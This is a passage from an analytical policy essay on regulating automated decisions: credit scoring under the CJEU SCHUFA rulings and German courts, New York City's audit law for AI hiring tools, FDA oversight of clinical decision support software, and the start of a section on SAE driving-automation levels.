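The test is how far the outcome depends on the earlier step. Suppose two lenders each receive 100 applications from people with low scores (the figures are invented). Lender A rejects 98 of them and Lender B rejects 55. Lender A looks very much like the banks in the Wiesbaden court's findings. Lender B departs from the score in 45 cases, which suggests its staff consider other things.

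But rejection rates alone can mislead. Lender A's applicants might also have low incomes and large debts, in which case a careful officer would have refused most of them without seeing a score. Lender A could test this by giving the same 100 files, with the scores removed, to comparable officers. If they refused 30, at least 68 people would have been denied a loan because of the score. If they refused 95, the score would have made little difference to the number of refusals, even though the lender almost always appeared to follow it.

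The CJEU relied on the simple finding about refusals and did not ask for such an experiment, which an applicant could hardly arrange. More modest evidence would include how often officers depart from the score, how long they spend on a file, whether they see payslips and bank statements, and whether they need a manager's permission to approve a low scorer.

Lender B's total could hide a different problem. Suppose 45 of its 100 applicants want small loans, and its software refuses them all because of their scores. Officers properly examine the other 55 applications and refuse 10. The overall rate is still 55 per cent, but the score alone decided the outcome for the 45 small borrowers. An assessor who rated the lender as a whole would probably clear it, while one who looked at each type of loan would not.

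### No threshold, and reviewers who change nothing

The CJEU did not say how many low scorers a lender must refuse before it counts as drawing strongly on the score. Lender A's 98 refusals would surely be enough, but a lender that refused 75 could not tell from the judgment whether its supplier's score was a decision. The Court also wrote of a score that plays a "determining role", which sounds more demanding than drawing strongly on it. A numerical limit would have been easier to apply but easier to exploit. With a limit of 90 per cent, Lender A could approve nine more low scorers, choosing those with the smallest loans, and treat the other 89 as before.

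Companies can also add a person to the process. If Lender A hired staff to open each file for ten seconds and confirm the refusal, it would still reject about 98 applicants, and the score would still count as a decision. The Court's approach handles such nominal review well because it depends on what happens to the applicants, not on whether a person confirmed the refusal.

It is less clear what would follow if the agency had an employee check its scores, because it could then argue that it no longer produced them solely by automated means. The CJEU did not need to say how much human work would make that argument succeed, because nobody disputed the point in OQ's case. For a company that calculates scores in bulk, it would be expensive to have employees review each one meaningfully, but not to have them glance at it.

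The judgment may also affect systems unrelated to credit. On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for others, as DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports. The comparison fits a score for job applicants well if recruiters invite only the highest scorers. It fits the payslip reader in the imaginary benefits office less well. The refusal depended entirely on its figure of €1,410, but copying an income figure does not evaluate a person as a credit score does, so a court might not call it a decision. Article 22 might therefore not apply to the payslip reader, even though a test of dependence would identify it as the dangerous step.

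### Who has to prove reliance

The CJEU left it to national courts to establish how much a lender relied on a score. According to Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, most German civil courts largely kept to their earlier case law and found new arguments for it. Munich's higher regional court, OLG München (2025), required a claimant who wanted to stop automated scoring to show specifically that a decision in his case had rested at least decisively on the score. Few rejected customers could do that without access to the bank's files.

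A regional court in Bavaria had been more generous three months earlier. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a woman had applied to a series of banks for consumer loans, typically of €2,500 or €3,000, and was refused every time. Some banks mentioned her poor score and others gave no reason. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions and that its contracts barred customers from processing the score automatically.

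The court presumed that the banks had relied heavily on the scores, since they had paid for them, and noted that SCHUFA offered no evidence that its customers decided differently. It considered it "highly unusual" for a bank to re-examine a refusal individually in largely automated mass business. For much larger loans, it accepted that even a good score might be only one of several criteria. The court did not measure any lender's refusal rate, so its view of banking practice was an inference, though a plausible one.

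LG Bayreuth ordered SCHUFA to pay the woman €3,000 in damages and to explain each score in question. For every piece of data used, SCHUFA had to state what the score would have been without it. This applies the hidden-score experiment one step earlier, showing how far the score depends on, say, one unpaid bill, rather than how far the loan depends on the score.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice settled much of the disagreement about proof on 21 October 2026. The claimant in its leading case had received a table of scores that SCHUFA sent to companies over the previous year. According to Pfitzer's *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a lawyer's account of the ruling, the probabilities reported to one bank ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and SCHUFA had not explained the difference.

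A claimant now has to show that the agency sent a score to a company and that the company made an adverse decision about a contract soon afterwards. The court then presumes that the company relied decisively on the score, and the agency must rebut the presumption. Pfitzer notes that the judges expressly departed from the stricter standards applied by six higher regional courts, including Munich's. They were also not persuaded by the argument that banks have a legal duty to check creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight banks give the score in practice.

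The presumption will sometimes be wrong. If Lender B's officers would have refused 50 of its 100 low scorers without seeing a score, SCHUFA's score had little effect on most of its 55 refusals, yet all 55 applicants could invoke the presumption. It still seems fair to place the burden on the agency, because it has a contract with the lender and can ask for its records, while the applicant usually has only a letter of refusal.

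### What the applicant can learn

SCHUFA formally won the October appeal. According to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), the Federal Court sent the leading case and three parallel ones back to the lower court in Dresden because that court had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed anyone. A person can demand an explanation of the calculation only if a third party relied decisively on the score. SCHUFA says it calculates its "base score" purely for the person's own information and sends it to nobody. If that is true, the base score has no significant effect and SCHUFA does not have to explain it under this rule.

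Hubrig objects that people can examine the system only after it has lost them a loan or a flat. The objection is strong, because it is more useful to learn of an error in the data before applying than after. But this delay follows fairly directly from a test based on actual reliance, since there is usually no reliance to examine before a refusal.

A second CJEU judgment, C-203/22 of February 2025, concerned the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria and clarified how much an agency must explain. According to Pfitzer, the agency need not hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation, but the person must be able to understand which of their data it used and how. Trade secrets have no absolute protection, so a court or authority must weigh the competing interests. The Federal Court applied this judgment and found SCHUFA's table of plus and minus signs inadequate where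 an automated decision exists. However, it saw no right under the GDPR to an explanation of how scientifically reliable the scoring model is. An applicant may therefore learn that frequent changes of address lowered her score without learning whether people who move often repay less.

### New rules in Germany and a proposal in Brussels

According to Michalsons, a law firm, OQ's case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law authorised the scoring. The German parliament has since replaced the disputed provision with section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which came into force on 20 November 2026. Six days later, Germany's data protection authorities set out their joint view in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). They regard the section as one of the exceptions to the Article 22 ban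 that the GDPR lets national laws make if they include safeguards. An agency that relies on it still needs a separate legal basis for processing personal data.

An agency that meets the new conditions has less reason to insist that only the bank decides, because its score can be lawful even if it counts as a decision. The agency may still want to avoid the duty to explain. The Datenschutzkonferenz's position also means agencies gain less by staying outside Article 22. If an agency bases its scoring on its legitimate interests, the authorities want it to take account of the considerations behind the section's lists of criteria, even if the score is not used for an automated decision.

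Article 22 has not changed so far. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, from the European Parliament, records the package's early stages. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) criticises the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also wants to clarify that a company may automate a decision even where a human could have made it.

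Barczentewicz (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that member states were still reworking the package in June 2026. As proposed, the amendment mainly concerns when companies may automate a decision. Courts would still have to determine whether a score counts as the decision, and they would probably keep asking how often lenders depart from the score.

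## New York City's hiring law: employers decide whether they are covered

New York City also regulates software according to how much a decision depends on it. Courts ruled on whether SCHUFA's scores counted as decisions, but each employer in New York decides for itself whether the city's hiring law applies to its software.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from screening people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. The fine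 is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

The audit compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the share of that group selected by the share for the group with the highest share. In an example from the city's rules, a tool advances 170 of 390 Black applicants (44 per cent) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52 per cent), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

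The law sets no minimum ratio. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 once it has published the figure. Federal discrimination law still applies.

An audit can also miss a serious fault because it covers only sex, race and ethnicity. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) mentions the first case of algorithmic hiring bias that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled, in 2023. The company, iTutorGroup, used software that automatically rejected all older applicants, and the city's audit would not have measured bias by age.

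### Three kinds of reliance

The law applies to software whose "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Read naturally, that could include a score that a recruiter considers among several factors. DCWP's final rule of April 2023 limits the phrase to cases where the employer relies solely on the output, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

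An employer does not avoid the law by leaving the final choice to a person. According to the City of New York, an employer needs an audit even if the tool only screens CVs at an early stage. But the rule excludes tools that only translate or transcribe text, such as a program that converts a CV from a PDF, so the supermarket chain's faulty CV parser would probably fall outside the law. An audit of the scoring module would reveal the jobs that the parser dropped only if two-column CVs were more common in one of the groups that the auditor compares.

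Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. Wright and colleagues call the definition an awkward mix of technical and organisational features. Like the European court's test for credit scores, the definition depends on how the recipient uses the output. But the most detailed of New York's three tests concerns how much weight the employer assigns to the output, not how often the employer follows it.

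### How a low weight can decide a shortlist

Suppose a shop receives 100 applications and will interview 20 people. The manager gives up to 35 points for experience and up to 35 for weekend availability. Software adds up to 30 points for the applicant's predicted "fit". Sixty applicants have the experience and can work every weekend, so they all start with 70 points. The other 40 get no points for at least one of the manager's criteria, so they cannot exceed 65 even with a perfect software score.

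All 20 interviews will go to people from the group of 60, and the software alone determines which ones, eliminating 40 people who met the shop's own requirements. Yet the shop does not rely solely on the software, and 30 points is less than 35. It can also argue that the software overruled nothing, because the manager had reached no conclusion about which of the 60 to invite. The shop would have a good case for skipping the audit.

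The law would apply if the maximum were 34 points for the software and 33 for each of the other criteria. The same 20 people would get interviews, provided the software gave each of them more than one point. A criterion's weight is the most points it can add, but its influence also depends on how much the applicants differ on it. In this shop, experience and availability carry more weight than the software but don't separate the 60 leading applicants.

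An employer might also split a program's score in two. A program whose score counts for 60 points out of 100, with experience counting for the other 40, clearly falls under the law. If the vendor replaces that score with separate 30-point scores for "skills" and "team fit", neither outweighs experience. An investigator might add the two together, but the rule compares "a simplified output" with each other criterion. Unlike the European Commission's draft guidelines, it does not explain how to treat two outputs from one program.

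Even an audit might not reveal a problem with the shop's shortlist. Suppose half of the 100 applicants are women, and 25 women and 25 men score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, but the shortlist could still contain 14 men and 6 women, because equal numbers above the median don't guarantee equal numbers among the highest scorers. Holistic AI, a company that audits such tools, raised a related concern in a January 2023 comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, warning that the measure could be misleading when scores form two clusters.

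### 391 employers and 18 audits

In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits and notices that the law requires. The students searched as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, but they did not submit applications. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited the employers to correct any errors.

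Of 391 employers, 18 had posted audit reports, 13 had posted notices, and only 11 had posted both. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, the researchers found 14 audits and 12 notices.

These numbers are very low, but they don't measure what share of employers broke the law. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply well to shops or warehouses. The students also couldn't see notices sent to applicants by email or post, which the law allows.

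The larger difficulty is that when a company has published no audit, outsiders cannot tell whether it needed one. The company may not use such software, or may use it only outside the three situations. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or be hiding an unfavourable audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for such cases, in which the missing audit proves neither compliance nor a breach.

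A published audit does not establish whether an employer is covered either. One employer posted its audit but wrote in a long disclaimer that it did not believe the law covered its tool.

Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for all public audits and had collected 44 reports by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. We can't tell from this how many audits are missing, because we don't know how those companies use their software for jobs in New York.

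### Lawful exclusion and evasion

Of the 26 employers that answered the Cornell survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also describes employers avoiding the tools altogether, which is another lawful reason for having no audit.

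The rule's wording appears to have affected some of these decisions. In ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, an adviser named White reports that several of his clients set aside audits after the final rule changed the definition. The clients said people were sufficiently involved in their decisions.

White's clients may have been right. One employer's recruiters might read every application and often ignore the score, while another's follow the score but its lawyer has written "one factor among several" into the hiring policy. Both employers could give White's explanation, and neither would publish anything. An investigator would need the weights, scores and shortlists to tell them apart, and would want to know whether the employer had changed its process or only its description of it. A process designed to avoid the law may still be lawful, as the shop's 30-point score probably is.

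The evidence that some employers hide audits is somewhat better. Wright and colleagues found that only 9 of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. They also cite interviews by Groves and co-authors in which auditors said that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post the results. If those accounts are accurate, the clients broke the law once they used the tools without posting the results. But the interviews do not show how often employers claim in bad faith that the law does not cover a tool, which is different from hiding an audit of a covered one.

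In both cases, employers have an incentive to say nothing. The researchers calculate that fines could reach $547,500 in a year, but a poor impact ratio might help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. A New York employer that decides it is outside the law does not have to file anything, whereas an EU provider must at least document and register an exemption.

### The State Comptroller's audit

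The New York State Comptroller's office audited how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In the audit, published in December 2025, the office called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but many never reached it. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, staff misdirected 75 per cent of the test calls. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that staff told one test caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation. The city did not record most of the calls as complaints about automated hiring tools, and its online instructions did not clearly explain how to make one. (Timko and Schmidt write for a consultancy that offers help with bias audits, so it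 has an interest in stricter enforcement.)

The auditors also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and public posting. The violations were only potential and one company could account for several, so the figure is not a count of companies that broke the law. Still, the difference suggests that the department's checks were superficial. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own formal workbook or consulted the city's technology office when making these judgements.

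All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. The comparison therefore shows how well DCWP read the documents it reviewed, but provides no information about companies that had wrongly decided they needed no audit. The same selection method would have excluded 373 of the 391 employers in the Cornell sample, because they had posted no audit.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because calls were misdirected and applicants who receive no notice may not know that software assessed them. The claim about resources is more credible, since Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had told the City Council that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

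Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. The department promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints and yearly checks on whether audits were up to date. It also agreed to interview employers, watch demonstrations of their tools and examine system documents. These steps could show whether a score carries as little weight as an employer claims.

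But the department declined to create a process for finding violations other than through complaints, to study why it received so few complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the auditors had identified. The new methods will therefore mostly reach employers that somebody has already reported. The law may allow the department to do more. Wright and colleagues wrote that it gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt, however, report that the Comptroller's office found the department could act proactively but rarely did.

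### The same definition under a new commissioner

The definition does not appear to have changed in 2026. In August, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still listed only the 2021 law and its original rule. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees and keeps the existing definition. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists plans to amend the chapter that contains the hiring rule, but that chapter covers consumer protection generally, so the plans may not concern hiring.

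Even so, enforcement may become tougher. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the new commissioner, Samuel Levine, is emphasising enforcement of existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that his department also has more money and staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More investigators could find more hidden audits, but they would have to apply the same three tests to the shop's 30-point score.

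Wright and colleagues would remove most of the employer's discretion by applying the law to any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. The shop would then need an audit, and so would an employer that bought a scoring tool and barely looked at the scores. Employers would also lose a reason to rely less on software.

That could burden large employers. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, told DCWP in 2023 that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 jobs in a year, and that waiting ten business days before using a tool would prolong staff shortages. A less burdensome change would be to keep the three tests but require employers to record the weights they use and save the scores from each hiring round. The shop already has those figures, and an investigator who compared them with the shortlist would soon see that the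 software had chosen all 20 people.

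## Medical software in the United States: rating each function separately

Unlike New York's hiring law, which covers a tool as a whole or not at all, US medical device law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that oversees these devices, regulate one function of a program but not another.

A hypothetical AI assistant runs on a family doctor's computer during appointments. It records the conversation, drafts a note for the patient's file, suggests a diagnosis and flags emergencies. In one appointment, a 61-year-old man with a cough and a fever says that he is short of breath even when sitting still, and that penicillin once made his lips swell.

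### Five kinds of excluded software

In US law, a product intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is generally a medical device, and software can be one too. Congress narrowed this definition in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. The exclusions, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*, cover five kinds of software function:

- administrative support, such as billing and appointments
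- encouraging a healthy lifestyle
- keeping patient records
- transferring, storing or displaying test results
- some clinical decision support, which helps health professionals choose a diagnosis or treatment

Congress chose these categories because they posed little risk to patients, according to a news report from the time, Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software*. FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) calls the result a "function-specific definition". A function has the same status on a phone as on a hospital server.

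Many functions that remain devices need the FDA's permission before they go on sale, but makers of some lower-risk devices only have to register them, follow manufacturing rules and report adverse events.

### The four criteria for decision support

Decision support software is exempt from device regulation only if it meets four criteria, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One is that the software must not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing. A single blood glucose result is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor counts as a pattern. The FDA concedes a continuum between the two.

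The software must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.

The remaining criterion is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that developers disclose which information the software used, how they developed and tested it, and which expected data were missing. In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions cannot meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. Urgency also increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion.

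This last criterion, unlike the European court's test for credit scores, depends on what the developer intends and makes possible. So exempt software stays exempt even if a doctor accepts every suggestion after a two-second glance.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, significantly narrowed the exemption compared with a 2019 draft, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions that were not in the statute.

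The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a small correction on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They found it unusual that the agency made changes of this size without asking for public comment.

The main change is that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single answer, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency still holds that a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction is more than a "recommendation", so the function remains a device. The new policy is enforcement discretion, not an exemption, so the FDA could withdraw it without asking Congress.

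The new policy removes a perverse incentive. Previously, a developer whose program identified pneumonia with high confidence had a reason to list bronchitis too, because showing several options was legally safer than showing one, even though the addition did not help the patient.

It also creates a difficulty. One of the FDA's examples is a program that usually lists several possible diagnoses but shows only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". In practice, the program itself will often determine whether they are improbable. If the assistant misses signs of a blood clot in the man's lung, it may show only pneumonia because of that mistake. The doctor would then have less reason to think of the clot than if she had seen a list.

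### The assistant's four functions

Recording is the easiest function to classify. The FDA's examples of software that is not a medical device include an app that records a clinical conversation and sends it to the patient.

The draft note is probably unregulated too, though less obviously. The exclusion for patient records covers software that stores, converts or displays the equivalent of a paper chart, as long as health professionals create or review the records and the software does not analyse them for diagnosis or treatment. The records must also be part of certified health technology, but the FDA does not enforce the device rules if only the certification is missing. A word-for-word transcript fits this exclusion well. A note fits less well because the program must select what matters, which goes beyond converting a format. However, the FDA's examples of exempt decision support include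 patient summaries such as discharge papers, so a vendor could argue for either exclusion. The argument would be weaker if the program added a diagnosis that the doctor had not mentioned.

The suggested diagnosis has a good chance of escaping regulation if the assistant uses only the man's words and test results, gives the doctor a list, and explains how his symptoms match a published guideline. It remains a device if the assistant also analyses the sound of his cough, so one microphone can supply both a regulated and an unregulated function. The FDA gives a similar example of software that diagnoses bronchitis from sound waves.

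The explanation may be the hardest part for a vendor that uses a large language model. In another FDA example, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and clearly describes its purpose and users. It is still a device because the doctor cannot see which information it took from the record or which variables influenced the result. A language model can write a persuasive paragraph about why it suggested pneumonia, but that may not be how it reached the answer. Links to the guideline and to the patient's own words would give the doctor something to check.

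The emergency flag is almost certainly a device. The FDA explicitly classifies software as a device if it analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis or a stroke, and raises an alarm. This applies even when the software uses no images or signals.

### When an unregulated function feeds a regulated one

A product like this falls under a separate policy, the FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020). The agency defines a function as "a distinct purpose of the product", so a program that stores, transfers and analyses data has three. When the FDA reviews a regulated function, it may assess how the others affect that function, but it does not otherwise review them.

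Suppose the emergency flag reads the draft note instead of the recording, and it fails to go off because the note wrongly states that the man is not short of breath. The FDA's policy deals with this problem well. It suggests that manufacturers ask, among other things, whether another function supplies data for a critical calculation. If so, and an error could do harm, the manufacturer should include the note in its hazard analysis, test the two functions together and report the results to the FDA. The supermarket's CV parser in the European example raised the same problem, and the FDA's policy addresses it without classing the whole product as high-risk.

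Now suppose the note gets the breathing right but leaves out the reaction to penicillin. The flag does not use allergies, so the omission cannot affect it. A colleague who sees the man the next week reads the note and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The omission has harmed the man without involving the regulated function, and the FDA's review would have had no reason to consider that harm.

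The vendor could also remove the emergency flag. If the diagnosis function qualified for the exemption, the FDA would then have no regulated function to review, but the note would be as reliable as before.

The FDA encourages manufacturers to keep regulated functions separate from the rest, because separation makes a fault or cyberattack less likely to spread. It also saves money. The consultancy Innolitics, in its introduction to a copy of the FDA policy, tells developers that a clean split can reduce their "regulatory overhead". This advice is legitimate and often good engineering, but a product that the FDA has cleared may contain functions the agency never assessed. The FDA plans to make this clear in its public summaries, though a busy doctor is unlikely to read them.

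### Changing an output to change its status

The FDA has published pairs of examples in which a small change turns a function it would leave alone into one it would regulate.

| Left alone | Regulated |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
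| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image to produce the findings |

The two versions in the last pair differ in substance, because a radiologist has examined the image in the first. The cardiovascular pair is easier to exploit. A developer could train a program to predict whether a patient will have a heart attack within a day, then display only "raised cardiovascular risk" without the time frame. The FDA could discover this from the design documents, but only if it had a reason to ask for them.

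Small differences in wording matter to the FDA too. When it revised its examples after the Cures Act, it changed software "assessing the need for immunization" to software "documenting the need", because "assessing" sounded like decision support. In a summary in the National Law Review, a lawyer advises companies that software is probably outside regulation if, among other things, it "offers options rather than commands".

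The assistant's vendor might apply this advice to the emergency flag by replacing a red alarm that reads "Possible sepsis: act now" with a line in the draft note that reads "Consider pneumonia, influenza, sepsis." The manual could state that the list is not for urgent decisions. The vendor could then argue that this was ordinary decision support, although the FDA could reply that detecting sepsis is urgent however the screen presents it. The change might also make the product more dangerous, because the doctor would notice an alarm while the man was in the room but might not read the note until the end of the day.

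### Errors in transcripts and notes

Studies of AI transcription and note-taking give reasons to doubt that clerical software does little harm. That assumption underlies both the exclusion of records from regulation and the EU's exemption for turning unstructured data into structured data.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2024) gave an early warning that speech recognition software can invent text. The researchers ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. The speakers included people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a comparison group without it. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained entire phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers judged 38 per cent of these inventions harmful, for example because they described violence or contained false information about people. The problem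 was more common among speakers with aphasia, who tend to pause for longer.

The recordings were not medical consultations, and the researchers tested the 2023 version of the system, so the figures are out of date. The kind of error still matters because the system invented fluent sentences, which a doctor is less likely to notice than the gibberish produced by a bad microphone.

Asgari and colleagues (2025) studied the next step, in which a language model turns a transcript into a note. Several of them worked for Tortus, which sells such a tool. Doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found that 1.47 per cent contained invented or incorrect information. They rated 44 per cent of those errors as major, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The notes also left out information from 3.45 per cent of the sentences in the transcripts,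 and the doctors rated about one in six of these omissions as major.

If 1.47 per cent of sentences contain an invention and errors are independent, about three in ten 25-sentence notes contain an invention, and about one in seven contains a major one. Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, so the true share of affected notes may be lower. The figures also combine several versions of the software, some worse than a company would sell. By improving its instructions to the model, the team reduced major errors below the rates earlier studies reported for notes written by people.

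A randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial products with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles. The doctors reported occasionally noticing clinically significant inaccuracies. The trial was closer to real practice than a laboratory test, but doctors can only report the errors they notice. They can spot an invented sentence by reading the note, but to spot a missing allergy they have to remember that the patient mentioned it, perhaps after seeing six other patients.

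The three studies show that a drafting function can introduce mistakes that matter to treatment, so the label "clerical" is a poor guide to how serious an error would be. The studies measure errors much better than injuries, and they don't show that AI notes harm more patients than the hurried notes doctors used to type themselves.

Mistakes in an electronic health record can also spread. *Are Electronic Health Records Medical Devices?*, a 2022 book chapter, describes how commentators have struggled to justify excluding these records from device law. The common arguments, that records inform decisions without replacing them and that companies constantly update them, also apply to many devices. The chapter's own explanation is that records are a poor fit for the FDA because they are interconnected across the whole health system. That may be a good reason to have another regulator oversee them,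 but the same interconnection means that an allergy missing from one note can mislead a colleague, a pharmacist and a hospital.

Under the U.S. Code, the government can still bring an excluded function back under device law if it finds the function reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comments. It must also consider how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed, which the original exclusion does not take into account.

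This power covers patient records, the display of test results and decision support, but not administrative or wellness software. A vendor would therefore benefit from presenting its note-taker as administrative support, perhaps on the grounds that it also prepares the bill. The FDA may also lack the evidence it needs, because a company that sells only an unregulated note-taker has no duty under device law to report a patient's injury. If the product also contains a regulated function, the FDA expects a report even when the manufacturer is unsure which function contributed to the harm. A hospital could use FMEA to look for such failures, but its findings would not automatically reach the FDA.

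### The British boundary

British authorities regulate at an earlier point, when the software begins to summarise. In guidance from April 2025, NHS England, which then ran the health service in England, said that a tool is probably not a medical device if it only produces a transcript that a qualified user can easily check, but probably is one if it uses generative AI to summarise the consultation. NHS England therefore expected summarising tools to have at least class I status with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the British device regulator. Class I is the lowest level, and most manufacturers in it declare their own compliance, so the British approach is less strict than it first appears. Still, the manufacturer of the imaginary assistant would have to assess the risks of its draft notes and report serious incidents. In the United States it could probably avoid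 both duties.

### The case for rating functions

There is a strong case for the FDA's practice of rating each function separately. Hospitals run a great deal of software, most of which books appointments, sends bills or displays results. Reviewing all of it as medical devices would be expensive and would take reviewers away from the programs that look for strokes. If the law rated whole products, a company that added an emergency flag to a record system might have to submit the appointment calendar for review as well, and might therefore decide not to offer the flag.

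Rating each function separately also makes one kind of evasion harder. A company cannot build a sepsis alarm into a record system and claim that the whole product only stores records, because the alarm is still rated on its own. Vendors can also improve unregulated software quickly. If a vendor learns that the notes its software writes omit allergies, patients benefit if it can correct the fault that week without worrying about a new submission.

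These are good reasons to rate functions separately, but they do not show that every function on Congress's list is low-risk. An appointment calendar and a program that drafts notes by choosing which of a patient's statements to keep are both clerical in some sense, but only the second could leave out an allergy. Lawmakers could keep rating each function separately and still move note drafting into a lightly regulated class like the British one, with a duty to test for omissions and report injuries.

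The FDA is reconsidering how it assesses generative AI, mainly for functions that already count as devices. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper, which drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The paper proposes a framework that assesses a device by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants the term "device" to exclude software functions that do not meet the legal definition. On that reading, the FDA would assess the harm a wrong diagnosis could do, but not the harm from a note that omits a patient's penicillin reaction.

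## Automated driving: the level label and the steps behind a fatal crash

SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published the most widely used classification of automated driving in 2014. It rates a feature by what the driver still has to do, whereas the FDA rates a software function by what it does for a doctor or patient.

### Levels based on the driver's role

The scale has six levels. The table below follows the columns of a summary that SAE International published with the first version.

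| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the automation cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, in limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, in all conditions | System | System |

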